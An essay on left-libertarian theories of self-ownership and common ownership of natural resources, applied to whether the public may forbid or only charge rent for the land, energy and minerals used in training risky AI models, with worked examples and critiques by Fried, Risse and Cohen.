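# Left-libertarian common ownership of natural resources and the public's claim over AI's inputs

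## What self-ownership and common ownership mean

Left-libertarianism is a family of theories of justice that joins two claims: each person owns herself, and natural resources such as land, minerals and air belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Libertarians of the right, of whom the philosopher Robert Nozick is the best known, also hold that people own themselves. They differ over the natural world, where they let individuals take private property with little or no payment to anyone else. (Anti-state socialists and anarchists have also long called themselves left-libertarians, but theirs is a separate tradition.)

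The theory bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because a developer who trains a large model needs land for data centres, electricity, ore for chips and cables, radio spectrum for wireless links, and data that many people have produced. Such a model could be dangerous, in that it might help someone build a weapon or might act against its developer's instructions. If the inputs belong to everyone, may the public refuse to let the developer use them, or may it claim only a share of the money? The leading left-libertarians wrote about land, oil and minerals, not the risks of AI, so anyone who wants their answer has to infer it from their principles.

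### Owning oneself

In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka (2005) hold that a person owns herself in the same way that she could fully own an inanimate object. Full ownership, on their account, is a bundle of five rights. The owner controls the use of the object, so she may use it and others need her permission. She has a right to compensation if someone uses it without her permission. She may enforce these rights, either by preventing a violation or by extracting what a violator owes. She may transfer them by sale, rental, gift or loan. Finally, she has an immunity against losing any of these rights without her consent. "Use" covers every way in which a person can physically affect an object, including effects that nobody foresaw.

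A person can hold some of the rights in the bundle without the others. Someone may have full control over a thing but no power to sell it, or a right to compensation but no control. Saying that natural resources belong to everyone therefore doesn't specify which of the five rights everyone has.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried doubted that the bundle of rights has any fixed content. Her *Left-Libertarianism* (2004) described left-libertarians as siding with the right on self-ownership and with the egalitarian left on the world's external resources, and questioned whether the combination amounts to a distinct theory. Vallentyne and colleagues concede part of the point about content. If my right to compensation from you is very strong, your immunity against losing what you own is weaker, so no single set of rights is the strongest for everybody. But they insist that control is determinate.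 Owning a hammer, for example, means that I need no one's permission to use the hammer as such, but it does not permit me to smash your car with it, since that would also be a use of the car.

Strict self-ownership is extremely demanding. If you put out a dangerous fire and a chip of stone flies a hundred yards and flicks my hand, you have violated my rights. Vallentyne and colleagues therefore describe a looser version, which leaves open whether an act violates someone's rights when any one of four conditions holds: the chance of touching the person is very small, the harm would be trivial, no one could reasonably have foreseen it, or the benefit to others is enormous. An AI system with a very small chance of killing a great many people would thus be an open case, despite the severity of the harm. Vallentyne (2012) himself defends the strict version in *Left-Libertarianism* and accepts that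 it is unjust to injure one person slightly in order to save millions, although he adds that decent people would typically do it.

Self-ownership does not settle who owns the rest of the world. In an earlier survey, *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice*, Vallentyne points out that other people could own every natural resource, so that even a full self-owner would need their permission to stand or breathe. Left-libertarians therefore add egalitarian ownership of natural resources as a separate principle, without trying to derive it from self-ownership. A critic can accept either principle and reject the other.

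### Owning the world

Vallentyne and colleagues define natural resources as things that have no moral standing and that no agent other than God has transformed. Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, as sentient beings do. Land, seas, air and minerals are natural resources in their original state. Chairs, buildings and even land cleared for farming are artifacts, which people have made partly out of natural resources. Chips and power stations are therefore artifacts too, even though they are made partly from minerals.

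The category of natural resources has unclear boundaries and can extend beyond soil and rock. The American economist Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* (1879) is a classic of the tradition, used the word "land" for all the materials, forces and opportunities that nature supplies, which covers sunlight and, by extension, radio spectrum. Steiner counts the genetic information that people inherit as a natural resource. Vallentyne adds that almost all libertarians would treat an abandoned artifact like a natural resource, because it is no longer anyone's private property and returns to the commons.

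Egalitarian ownership of these things can take many forms, and Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka list four of them.

- Under common use, anyone may use natural resources as long as she respects other people's self-ownership, but no one may appropriate them, that is, make them her private property. Vallentyne's picture is the public park bench: you may sit on it, but once you get up you cannot keep anyone else off.
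- Under joint ownership, any use of natural resources requires collective approval, for example by a majority. A milder version requires approval only for appropriation.
- On the equal-share view, anyone may appropriate unowned resources without asking, but whoever holds more than an equal share by value owes the rest of humanity the difference. The measure of value is what the rights would fetch in a competitive market, and Steiner is the main modern defender.
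- On the equal-opportunity view, which Otsuka and Vallentyne favour, anyone may appropriate as long as others keep an equally valuable opportunity for a good life, or receive something that makes up for the loss. People with poorer natural endowments can therefore claim a larger part of the value.

Writers use "owned in common" loosely for all four, but in the 2005 paper it means only common use. Vallentyne had classified the park-bench arrangement as joint ownership in his earlier survey. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne hold that natural resources belong to all individuals and also that they are initially unowned, in the sense that nobody needs permission to use them. These claims are consistent because "belong" refers there to a claim on the resources' value, not to control over them.

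In the *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke distinguishes two kinds of common. In the original common of the world, a man may gather acorns without anyone's consent, and Locke argues that he would have starved if he had needed it. Land that remains common by the law of a country is the joint property of that country or parish, and no one may enclose any of it unless the fellow-commoners agree. The claim that spectrum or minerals are "common property" could refer to either kind.

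### A say and a share

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish who has an entitlement from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it as long as they pay a value that a public body has set.

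Their example is a house. If Marshall wants to live in Taney's house, he has to make an offer, and Taney can turn down any sum at all. If the government wants the same house for a road, it can use eminent domain, its power to take private property for compensation. Taney then receives the official valuation, and it does him no good to protest that he would have held out for more. He owns the house in both cases. (Calabresi and Melamed also describe a rule of inalienability, which forbids even a willing owner to sell, for instance when Taney is drunk.)

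A say is a right to permit a use, forbid it or set conditions on it, and a property rule protects it. A share is a right to part of the value, and a liability rule is enough to protect it. Someone with a say can usually get a share as well, by naming a price for her consent. But someone whose only right is to payment cannot stop a buyer who is willing to pay.

In Vallentyne's view, a liability rule initially protects natural resources, but a property rule does not. Anyone may therefore use or appropriate them without consent, but those who take too much owe compensation. The equal-share and equal-opportunity views thus give the public a share of natural resources, while joint ownership gives it a say in how they are used. Common use doesn't fit either description well. Under it, a developer could dig up ore without asking or paying, but she could not stop someone else from taking it once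 she had put it down. This might well make a data centre impracticable, but nobody would have a right to forbid one.

For most of the tradition's history, its writers have asked for a share of natural resources or their value. Locke held that God gave the earth to mankind in common and that each man nevertheless makes a thing his own by his labour, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Left-libertarians read it as a demand for equality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* rejects that reading as an interpretation of Locke himself. A century later, in the 1790s, the pamphleteer Thomas Paine started from the same premise. He argued in *Agrarian Justice* that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race, and so everyone who holds cultivated land owes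 the community a ground-rent. He wanted a national fund to pay each person fifteen pounds at twenty-one and ten pounds a year from the age of fifty. Vipra's *AI automation is enclosure* (2024) models a case for "data rent" from AI firms on that ground-rent. George used stronger language than Paine, writing "We must make land common property." He considered having the state take over all land and lease it to the highest bidders, which would have given the public a landlord's powers. But he preferred to leave existing titles in place and tax away the rent, partly because public letting might bring favouritism and corruption. "We may safely leave them the shell, if we take the kernel," he wrote. Academic philosophers revived these ideas from the 1970s. According to Pomona College's course notes on his 1976 paper, Allan Gibbard concluded that libertarian premises do not support widespread private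 ownership free of obligations to others. Vallentyne's *Left-libertarianism: A primer* names Baruch Brody, James Grunebaum, Steiner, Philippe Van Parijs and Otsuka as the writers who followed over the next two decades. Of these, Grunebaum stands out for requiring collective consent.

### The argument for a public say

The argument for a right to refuse a risky AI system has five premises. None of the philosophers above makes this argument; it is reconstructed from the theory.

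1. Natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way.
2. The inputs of frontier AI (land, energy, minerals, spectrum and shared data) are natural resources, or people make them from natural resources.
3. Whoever owns a resource controls its use, and may therefore permit a use, forbid it or set conditions on it.
4. This control survives manufacture, so that it still holds when ore has become a chip or gas has become electricity.
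5. To train or run a model that puts many people at serious risk is to use these resources in a way that their owners may refuse.

It follows that the public may refuse such a model, or allow it only on conditions.

Right-libertarians deny that natural resources belong to everyone in any egalitarian sense, so they reject the argument from the outset. Someone who accepts the general principle may still doubt that it covers AI's inputs. Land and ore easily fit the definition of natural resources, but people wrote the books and took the photographs in a training set, and they may have claims as the makers.

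The premise about control divides left-libertarians. It is true of full ownership, where control is the central right. But Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne give the public a claim to value rather than full ownership of natural resources, and a developer who pays what she owes has met that claim. Only a defender of joint ownership can accept the premise unchanged, and the milder version of joint ownership supports it only where the developer wants to appropriate something.

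Vallentyne and colleagues observe that producing any artifact requires some natural resources, which is why they think the rules for acquiring resources come first. This gives the public some claim to a chip but does not determine how large the claim is. Paine thought that the value of an improvement belongs to the person who made it, and only the earth beneath it to the community. Locke attributed nine-tenths of the value of useful products to labour, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. On figures like these, the public's share of a finished chip would be small. Even a small share could carry a veto, however, since a person who owns a hundredth of a thing under a property rule can withhold consent to the use of her part.

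The last premise depends on what counts as using a resource. Since "use" includes unforeseen physical effects on an object, the developer plainly uses the land under her data centre and the metal in her machines. It is less clear that she is also using them when the model later harms people far away. The example of the hammer and the car suggests that the wrong lies in what happens to the car, and that the car's owner is the one who may complain. If so, the people whom a model endangers already have an objection as owners of themselves, whoever owns the ore. Common ownership would add something only if it allowed people to object to the use of the ore itself, before the model had harmed anyone and whether or not they were among those at risk.

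## Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne: payment without permission

Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne would all let a developer take natural resources without asking. Other people can claim from her a fair share of the resources or, on most versions, money instead. The applications to an AI developer below are again inferences from their principles.

### Steiner's argument from titles

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, asks why a libertarian should treat natural resources as special when every kind of property needs a justification. His answer starts from the view that if I have a right against you, I alone can hold you to your duty or release you from it. He also holds that people's duties must be jointly performable, so respecting one person's right can never make it impossible to respect another's.

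He thinks many of the rights people claim fail this second test. Suppose one person has a right to do whatever makes her town safer, and another has a right to do whatever advances science. If both need the only power station tonight, one has to give way. Steiner thinks this conflict arises because the rights are described by the purpose or intended consequences of an action. Rights over separate things do not conflict in this way, because I can keep off your field while you keep off mine. He concludes that a consistent set of rights must consist of property rights or rights that reduce to them.

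A public that wants to refuse a risky model might claim a right "that nobody build dangerous AI", but this right defines the forbidden action by its consequences. Steiner would presumably recognise it only if someone could restate it as a right over particular things, such as each person's own body or share of the ore.

The next step concerns made things. Nobody can make something out of nothing, so every artifact has natural resources among its ancestors, and a title to the artifact can be no better than the titles to those ancestors. Steiner's comparison is with the English crown: Elizabeth's title to the throne depends on those of William the Conqueror and his predecessors. In the same way, a developer's title to a chip depends on somebody's title to the copper and silicon in it. Labour is an ancestor too. It belongs to the labourer because each person owns herself, and for that reason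 a slave-owner has no just title to what his slaves produce. (Parents make their children, which seems to put the children's self-ownership in doubt. Steiner replies that parents also use inherited genetic information, which he counts as a natural resource.)

The argument then depends on how anyone gets a just title to natural resources, which Steiner explains by appealing to a fundamental right to equal freedom. Before anyone takes a resource, all are equally free to use it. Whoever takes more than an equal portion forcibly excludes others from something they would have been free to use, and owes them redress. Once the whole world has owners, they must all provide this redress by paying the value of the natural resources they hold into a fund, ultimately a global one, and everyone everywhere has a right to an equal portion of it. Steiner would rather pay this as an initial capital grant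 than as a regular income, since people could then decide for themselves how soon to spend it and what to risk. He denies that it is a welfare benefit, because people receive it as redress from those who hold more than their portion.

The argument about titles is the stronger part, since it is hard to deny that a chip contains minerals or that theft of the minerals would taint the title to the chip. The step to payment is more open to doubt, because joint performability does not favour payment over permission. Everyone could obey a rule against using ore without a majority vote by leaving the ore alone. Steiner excludes the vote by further claiming that each person starts out free to use the world without other people's permission. Someone who thinks the world starts out as joint property will reject that claim.

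### Ten people and a developer

In a hypothetical world of ten people, natural resources have a total rent of 100 a year. (Resource rent is what natural resources would fetch in a competitive market, excluding any improvements people have made to them.) One of the ten, an AI developer, holds a site, a gas field and some ore with a combined rent of 40, and the other nine hold the remaining 60. She pays 40 into Steiner's fund and receives 10, a tenth of the total. Her net payment of 30 goes to the other nine, who pay in 60 and receive 90.

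In general, a person's net payment is *r* − *R*/*n*, where *r* is the rent on what she holds, *R* is the total rent and *n* is the number of people. Her profits do not appear in the formula, so if her model earns 500 a year and rents stay the same, she still pays 30.

Vallentyne's *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income* distinguishes two ways of running such a scheme. In the gross version, everyone pays the full rent and draws an equal portion, as above. In the net version, the developer pays only the 30 by which her holding exceeds her portion, and only people who hold less than 10 receive anything. Each person ends up with the same wealth under either version. Vallentyne still thinks the choice matters to justice, because a state that takes 40 from someone who owes 30 resembles a thug who forces a man to hand over money and then returns it. He expects most libertarians to prefer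 the net version, which pays no universal dividend. Steiner's pooled fund follows the gross version, although his idea of redress for holding too much would fit the net version at least as well.

Now suppose the developer stops making weather forecasts and trains a model that has a one in a hundred chance of killing all ten people. She uses the same site, gas and ore. If they would still rent for 40, and everyone else's holdings for 60, she pays what she paid for the forecasts, because the danger affects her payment only if it changes somebody's rent.

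| Case | Rent of her holdings | Total rent | Equal portion | Her net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 40 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Dangerous model, rents unchanged | 40 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Danger lowers the rent of the neighbours' land by 10 | 40 | 90 | 9 | 31 |
| Rivals who want to train similar models bid up her site by 10 | 50 | 110 | 11 | 39 |

When the neighbours' land loses 10 in value, the developer's payment rises by only 1, because all ten people share the loss equally. Each ends up with 9 instead of 10, so the nine neighbours bear nine-tenths of the damage. Her payment rises much more when rivals compete for her site. The public's income from the resource then grows because more people want to do the dangerous thing.

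The payment therefore does little to control risk, and Steiner did not design it for that. It measures what others give up by not having the resources, not the harm she might do with them. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, he and Vallentyne add a condition on spoiling or destroying resources, which might give the neighbours a complaint about damage to their land. As self-owners, they can also complain about the danger to their lives. Neither complaint comes from her holding 40 rather than 10.

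### Equal opportunity in place of equal value

Vallentyne objects that equal portions ignore differences in people's genes and childhoods. One person can still have what he calls "fabulous life prospects" while another with equally valuable land has miserable ones. He and Otsuka therefore prefer to equalise opportunities for a good life.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, allows a person to acquire unowned resources only if she leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous when they allow each holder to reach the same level of welfare. He illustrates this with an island on which the disabled inhabitants own all the beachfront and the able-bodied own the farmland. The able-bodied trade food for access to the beach, and nobody has to be forced to work for anyone else. Otsuka sees no injustice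 if two equally talented people start with equal shares but end the year with unequal wealth because one worked and saved while the other relaxed on the beach.

Suppose, then, that one of the developer's nine neighbours is disabled. He would need resources worth 28 a year to have as good an opportunity as an able-bodied person has with 8. These shares use up the whole 100, since 28 + (9 × 8) = 100. The developer is able-bodied, so her fair share falls from 10 to 8 and she owes 32 instead of 30. If the disabled man holds nothing, 28 of this goes to him. The remaining 4 goes to the other eight, who hold 60 and can claim 64. Under equal portions he would have received 10. (Steiner gets part of the way to this result by taxing parents on valuable genetic information.)

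If the disability were so severe that even the whole fund of 100 a year left the man worse off than the others are without any resources, he would receive all of it and they would receive nothing. Vallentyne suspects that the real world is somewhat like this. He mentions an estimate that natural resource rents in developed countries come to 15 to 20 percent of GDP, with some of that rent coming from public services such as roads and policing. He doubts that rents are large enough to equalise opportunities, in which case at least some of the best-endowed people would get nothing. On this view, the worse off have first claim to "the public's share" of AI's inputs, and many members of the public might never receive a payment.

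Otsuka uses two cases to argue that a theory can charge people for land and still say that they own themselves and their labour. In one, a woman weaves clothes out of her own hair and the state takes half of them. Because she used nothing but her mind and body, the tax infringes her self-ownership. In the other, the state makes a farmer give half her harvest to hungry orphans. If she had bought the land on condition that she share the harvest, the state would only be holding her to her agreement. Otsuka suggests that all ownership of land might carry such a condition. An AI developer is in the farmer's position, because its engineers own their ingenuity but cannot train a model without land, power and metal.

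If a duty to share can be attached to land without infringing anyone's self-ownership, as in the farmer's case, then it seems a duty not to use the land for something that endangers other people could be too. Otsuka does not draw this implication. His theory lacks such a safety condition because his rule for acquiring resources concerns only how much is left for others, not because self-ownership rules the condition out.

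The duty to leave a fair share continues after a person takes the resource. Vallentyne imagines two people who divide the world fairly between them. Ten years later two more people appear, through no choice of the first two, making the old division unfair. A change in the value of resources, such as a discovery of oil, can also upset it. So a developer could not settle her debt with one payment at the start. If demand for data centres doubled the rent of her holdings to 80 while her neighbours' stayed at 60, an equal portion would rise from 10 to 14 and her net payment from 30 to 66.

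Otsuka applies the same idea across generations. On his reading of Locke, as Vallentyne and colleagues explain it, the members of each generation must ensure that when they die, resources at least as valuable as those they acquired become unowned, so that their successors can acquire shares of their own. Otsuka accepts that this would make bequests impossible. A founder could not leave her gas field to her children, and if she had burned the gas, she would have to leave something else of equal value unowned. The rule is harder to apply to companies, because a company can exist indefinitely. Unless the rule applied to the shareholders, a company could keep its sites for ever.

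### Taking without asking

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka all allow the developer to take some resources without her neighbours' consent. Vallentyne argues that every action uses some land or air, so people who needed permission for each use would have no freedom of action. He adds that asking everyone is usually impossible or very difficult, and that it is unnecessary when someone takes no more than her fair share, because she leaves the others theirs. Steiner reaches the same conclusion from equal freedom, since a person who must wait for her neighbours' approval is not free to use what they are all supposed to be equally free to use. Otsuka's rule depends only on what remains for other people to acquire, so it does not require their approval.

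Natural resources are therefore protected only by a liability rule, and the market sets any payment due. A neighbour who is terrified of the model and would not agree to it for any sum receives the same amount as he would if he did not mind it.

Otsuka's rule limits how much a person may acquire but sets no price for exceeding the limit, and Vallentyne acknowledges that the requirement to pay competitive rent is not in Otsuka's book. Taken strictly, the rule lets the developer acquire resources worth 8 and no more. She would have to buy or rent the other 32 from people who had acquired their own shares, and each of them could refuse, but only for his own land or ore. The nine cannot outvote a member who wants to sell, so the developer needs only enough willing sellers to make up the 32.

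Vallentyne's fullest list of ownership rights includes an immunity from owing rent merely for possessing a thing. An owner of natural resources lacks this immunity, because she owes rent on whatever exceeds her share. Once she has paid, she can decide how to use her site and keep everyone else off it. The public therefore gets a share of the value of AI's natural inputs but, once it has received that share, has no say in what the developer does with them.

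The public also could not easily recover a say through ordinary legislation. Otsuka holds that a government has legitimate authority only over people who have freely consented to it. Anyone who refuses keeps the opportunity to acquire or buy land outside every jurisdiction and govern herself there. Vallentyne thinks that something like a state can be just without such consent, but only if it does no more than prohibit violations of individual rights. A licensing law for large models would have to meet that condition, and it would if training the model violated the rights of the people it put at risk, regardless of who owned the ore.

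### If the developer does not pay

Suppose the developer keeps her 40 and neither pays into the fund nor draws from it. The others pool their 60 and receive 6.67 each, which leaves each of them 3.33 short of an equal portion. Together they have a claim against her for 30. Vallentyne regards such claims as enforceable, so a state or anyone else may collect the money by force on behalf of claimants who agree.

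Steiner's principle about titles appears to entitle the public to much more than payment of a debt. If the developer's title to the ore is defective, so is her title to the chips she made from it, and presumably to the machines that run her model. Could the public then shut the model down because it was never properly hers?

If the developer's title to the chips were defective, she could not rightfully keep other people away from them, but the public would not thereby gain the right to decide what happens to them. If nobody has a good title, one neighbour could unplug the machines and another could plug them back in without either violating anyone's property rights. The chips also embody the engineers' labour, and their title to that may be perfectly good. Steiner does not explain in this paper how to treat an object when the title to some of its inputs is good and the title to others is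 not. Money seems the obvious remedy, since seizing a chip for its minerals would also take the engineers' work.

The developer can in any case repair her title by paying. Steiner writes in a footnote that an excessive holding violates other people's equal freedom when it is "unredressed", which implies that redress removes the violation. But he also describes the underlying duty as a duty to forbear from taking or keeping too much, and on his theory a right-holder may insist on performance. On this reading, her neighbours would then be able to refuse the money and demand the excess back. The footnote and the idea of a fund make this reading unlikely. Even if it were correct, she could still run a dangerous model on her own tenth of the world's resources.

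The principle also applies too widely to serve as an objection to AI developers in particular. No global fund of Steiner's kind exists, so by his standard everyone who holds more than an equal portion has a defective title. Most manufactured things, including those that regulators and protesters use, were made at some stage from resources held under such a title. This is a reason to set up the fund, but a weak reason to stop one company while letting everyone else keep what they hold.

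Vallentyne instead holds that a person who takes more than her share loses some of her initial freedom to use herself as she likes, because she acquires a duty to promote equality. But *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism* limits this duty to what the payment she owes could efficiently achieve. A developer who defaulted would therefore have to find the money but would keep the right to choose what to build.

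### Is it a distinct theory?

Fried's 2004 review makes two charges. The first is that self-ownership has too little fixed content, which she argues partly from hard cases. Suppose I stand two feet away and blow smoke in your face, or imitate your voice in a commercial and pass myself off as you. If you can stop me, I lose some control over my own body, and if you can't, you lose some control over yours. Fried doubts that self-ownership can settle which of us should prevail. She also points out how much its supporters disagree about taxation. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who eventually gave up self-ownership, agreed with the libertarian right that redistributive taxation amounts to part-ownership of other people. Otsuka's version permits any tax on the talented as long as it does not force them to choose between working for the badly off and starving.

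Vallentyne and colleagues answer that control, at least, is determinate. This works for organ theft and forced labour, but it leaves open the rights to compensation and enforcement, which matter most for AI. They claim determinacy for cases in which an owner is not making an incursion on anyone else's property. Whether a developer who imposes a small chance of death is making such an incursion, and what the people at risk may do about it beforehand, are largely questions about enforcement and compensation. Imposing such a risk is more like blowing smoke than stealing a kidney, and their reply does not resolve Fried's doubts about the smoke case.

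Fried's second charge is that left-libertarianism is "liberal egalitarianism in drag". Liberal egalitarians, such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, want to protect individual liberty while limiting inequalities that people did not choose. Fried observes that left-libertarians keep adding to the list of things that everyone owns. George proposed taxing land. Van Parijs would consider including every external means that affects a person's capacity to pursue a good life, and even a work ethic that people absorb from their culture. With a list that long, almost everything an AI developer uses would be common property, and little of the developer's income would be safely private. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) came close to saying that Otsuka had changed only the label, because his reconciliation seemed to give liberal egalitarians nearly everything they wanted and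 libertarians almost nothing.

Fried also finds a mismatch between how these schemes raise money and how they spend it. She asks why a just state may give more to untalented people because they lack talent if it may not take more from talented people because they have it. The developer, for example, pays according to the rent of her land, but the disabled man receives money according to his disability.

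Otsuka answers this well by imagining a government that gives public land to people who inherited little, until their total holdings are worth as much as everyone else's. People with large inheritances keep all their land, so the policy does not infringe their property rights. Similarly, letting a disabled person acquire more of the unowned world takes nothing from an able-bodied person's body or skills. Fried is right that the motive is egalitarian, but a libertarian can object only if someone's rights are violated, and it is not clear that anyone's are.

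On the general charge, Vallentyne and colleagues write that some of them are "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians", but they still see differences. Left-libertarians would let people sell themselves into slavery, which most liberal egalitarians would not allow. Left-libertarians also usually want to equalise across the whole world, whereas Rawls confined his strongly egalitarian principles to a single society. Followers of Rawls ask how to divide the fruits of social cooperation, whereas left-libertarians first ask how anyone could come to own the resources used to produce them. A talented person can plausibly claim more of what she helped to produce, but her talent is a much weaker reason to give her a larger share of a world that nobody produced. Daskal (2010), in *Libertarianism Left and Right, the Lockean Proviso, and the Reformed Welfare State*, considers this a compelling reason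 for liberal egalitarians to take libertarianism seriously. Fried (2005), in *Left-libertarianism, once more*, was not persuaded by Vallentyne and colleagues and restated both charges.

Fried is largely right about Otsuka and Vallentyne on who should end up with how much, and they have little reason to object. But left-libertarianism still differs from liberal egalitarianism over risk, because it gives the public fewer grounds for restricting a dangerous technology. A liberal egalitarian government can restrict one for ordinary reasons of public policy, as it restricts explosives. On Vallentyne's view, the state needs to identify someone whose rights the developer is violating, or rent that she has not paid.

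### Do its two halves belong together?

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues against combining self-ownership with egalitarian ownership of natural resources. In *Can There be "Libertarianism without Inequality"?*, Risse (2003) argues that the reasons for the two are in deep tension, so anyone who accepts one for those reasons ought to reject the other. He intended this as a case against libertarian thinking in general, not as support for the right. In *Does left-libertarianism have coherent foundations?*, Risse (2004) directs the charge at Otsuka's version. He thinks its defenders can either leave the theory incomplete, to be filled in with commitments that most of them do not want, or accept that it is philosophically shallow, and he finds both options unsatisfactory.

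Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, finds a similar tension in Otsuka's rule, under which a person may take less of the world the more able she is. He thinks the tension falls short of a contradiction and compares it to the position of a man who holds that his wife must be faithful and that he need not be. Both claims could be true, but the man's position is incoherent unless he has a good rationale for holding both. In the ten-person world, the able-bodied members' shares fell from 10 to 8 because of what they can do with their own minds and bodies. If self-ownership is supposed to secure wide freedom to live as one chooses, and not just a formal title to oneself, a rule that gives people less land because they are more capable seems to work against it.

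Vallentyne and colleagues answer Risse by denying that a coherent theory needs a single justification for all its principles. People direct their own lives and have full moral standing, and self-ownership reflects that status by explaining why it is wrong to interfere with their bodies. Minerals have no moral standing and nobody made them, so an egalitarian rule suits them better. Because the two principles cover different kinds of thing, they can have different justifications.

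The reply defeats any demand that both halves of the view come from one source, which few moral theories could meet. It does not fully answer Risse's complaint that the grounds conflict, since two principles with separate grounds can still conflict. Otsuka is the most exposed of the three to this complaint, because he wants people to own their talents and also wants to cancel the effect of those talents on their opportunities. His land reform case shows that he can do both without violating anyone's self-ownership, but not why someone who cares about the first aim should care about the second.

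Steiner derives both self-ownership and equal claims to resources from the right to equal freedom, which appears to avoid the problem, but Vallentyne has cast doubt on how much that right can support. In *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson*, a reply to a right-libertarian, Vallentyne (2013) grants that an egalitarian proviso is compatible with the greatest equal negative liberty, meaning freedom from interference. He adds that radical right-libertarianism is also compatible with it, and that all the difficulty lies in justifying one set of rights over another. If so, equal freedom does not by itself require the developer to pay 30 rather than nothing, and Steiner needs a further argument to get from it to equal portions.

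A reader persuaded by Risse could give up self-ownership and keep common ownership, and she might then have a stronger claim over risky uses. Steiner and Vallentyne set joint ownership aside largely because they doubt that self-ownership can mean much to people who need collective consent to use any natural resource. Someone who cares less about self-ownership therefore has less reason to accept payment in place of permission.

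## Joint ownership and the right to refuse

Joint ownership is the one form of common ownership that gives the public a direct say. If the ten people in the earlier example own the world jointly, the developer cannot secure her site, gas field and ore by paying 30 a year. She needs the others' consent, and they may refuse. Cohen (1986) compares joint ownership to a house that belongs to two people. Neither may wall off a third of it against the other's will, even if what remains is worth more than the other's share of the whole used to be.

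### Why anyone should have to ask

The case for joint ownership starts from a premise all left-libertarians accept, that nobody made the earth. A person who fences off a field puts everyone else under a duty to stay out without their agreement. If she had no better claim to the field than they did, it is hard to see how she could impose that duty alone. Offering money doesn't obviously help, because a stranger cannot usually bind us to new duties by paying a price we never accepted.

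But a veto also restricts people. In another of Fried's examples, Scarlett's right to run a meat-rendering plant means her neighbours can't stop the smell, but giving them a veto would let them stop her from running the plant. So the argument shows that taking land restricts other people, but not that the taker needs their permission.

Cohen gives the example of two people, A and B, who live off the same open land. He uses letters for the quantities, but suppose each gets 5 bushels of wheat a year. A then encloses nearly all the land and hires B for 6 bushels. Because A organises the work well, output rises to 14 and A keeps 8. Nozick would allow this, since B is no worse off than if the land had stayed open. Cohen thinks this test is too lenient. B might have been able to organise the work equally well, and have chosen not to enclose the land only out of consideration for A, in which case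 A profits from being more ruthless. B might even design the new way of working, while A does nothing except enclose the land.

The case is hardest for Cohen when B has no talent for organising, so that only A could have raised output above 10. Cohen argues that the enclosure is then justified only if A and B did not jointly own the land at the outset. If they did, B may forbid the enclosure even though he would gain a bushel from it, and he may have good reason to, because refusing lets him bargain for more than 6.

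Cohen complains that Nozick assumes without argument that the world was originally unowned and free for anyone to take. The complaint is fair, but it does not establish that the world was jointly owned. Cohen refers to a 1977 article by John Exdell for a defence of joint ownership, and also finds the idea in some of Steiner's early papers. *Are freedom and equality compatible?* (Cohen 1995) begins with Rousseau's attack on the first man to enclose land, which ends by declaring that the earth belongs to no one. But unowned land has no owners to consult, so a defender of the veto needs the stronger premise that everyone owns the earth together.

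### Able and Infirm

Cohen's best-known example of joint ownership appears in the second part of *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986). Two people, Able and Infirm, each own themselves and jointly own everything else. Able can work the land, but Infirm can produce nothing. Both are rational and self-interested, and neither wishes the other harm. Able may refuse to work because he owns his labour, and Infirm may refuse to let Able use the land because they own it jointly. Both die if nothing is produced, and Cohen stipulates that Able cannot become sole owner of the world by outliving Infirm.

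The outcome depends on how much Able can produce. Suppose each man needs 2 units of food to survive. If Able can produce only 1, both die whatever they agree. If he can produce 3, there is enough for only one of them. Infirm gains nothing by using his veto, so Able lives and Infirm dies. If Able can produce 4, Infirm will refuse permission unless he gets 2, and both just survive. If Able can produce more than 4, they have to bargain over the surplus.

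Now let the output be 10. Suppose that without an agreement Able would get *a* and Infirm would get *i*, and that they split the gain from agreeing equally. Able then receives

*a* + (10 − *a* − *i*)/2.

Under joint ownership *a* and *i* are both 0, because either man can prevent all production, so each receives 5. If they instead divided the land into two private halves, then without a deal Able would have the 5 he could grow on his half and Infirm would still have nothing. The formula would then give Able 7.5 and Infirm 2.5, because Able's talent earns him more only when he can use it without Infirm's agreement.

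Cohen does not rely on this formula, and he acknowledges that theorists disagree about how such bargains end. He expects the outcome to depend on what the two men want and how strongly, but not on which of them produces the food. If Able dislikes the work, he can expect something extra. Suppose the work is as bad for him as losing 1 unit of food. An equal split of the gain then gives him 5.5 units and Infirm 4.5. But he gets nothing extra for being the one with the talent. Cohen compares them to two people who want to buy something for $101, when one has $100 and the other has $1. Neither can buy it alone, so the person with $100 cannot insist on a larger part of it merely because she is putting in more.

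Cohen was testing the argument that if people own themselves, large inequalities are unavoidable unless someone violates their rights. He was not recommending that anyone live this way. Able and Infirm own themselves and still end up equal, so the argument needs a further premise about who owns the world. In a 1996 review in the London Review of Books, David Miller stresses that Cohen did not aim to defend self-ownership. By Miller's account, Cohen's ideal resembled a greatly enlarged kibbutz, whose members choose their own work, share the product equally and believe that justice requires them to use their talents for one another.

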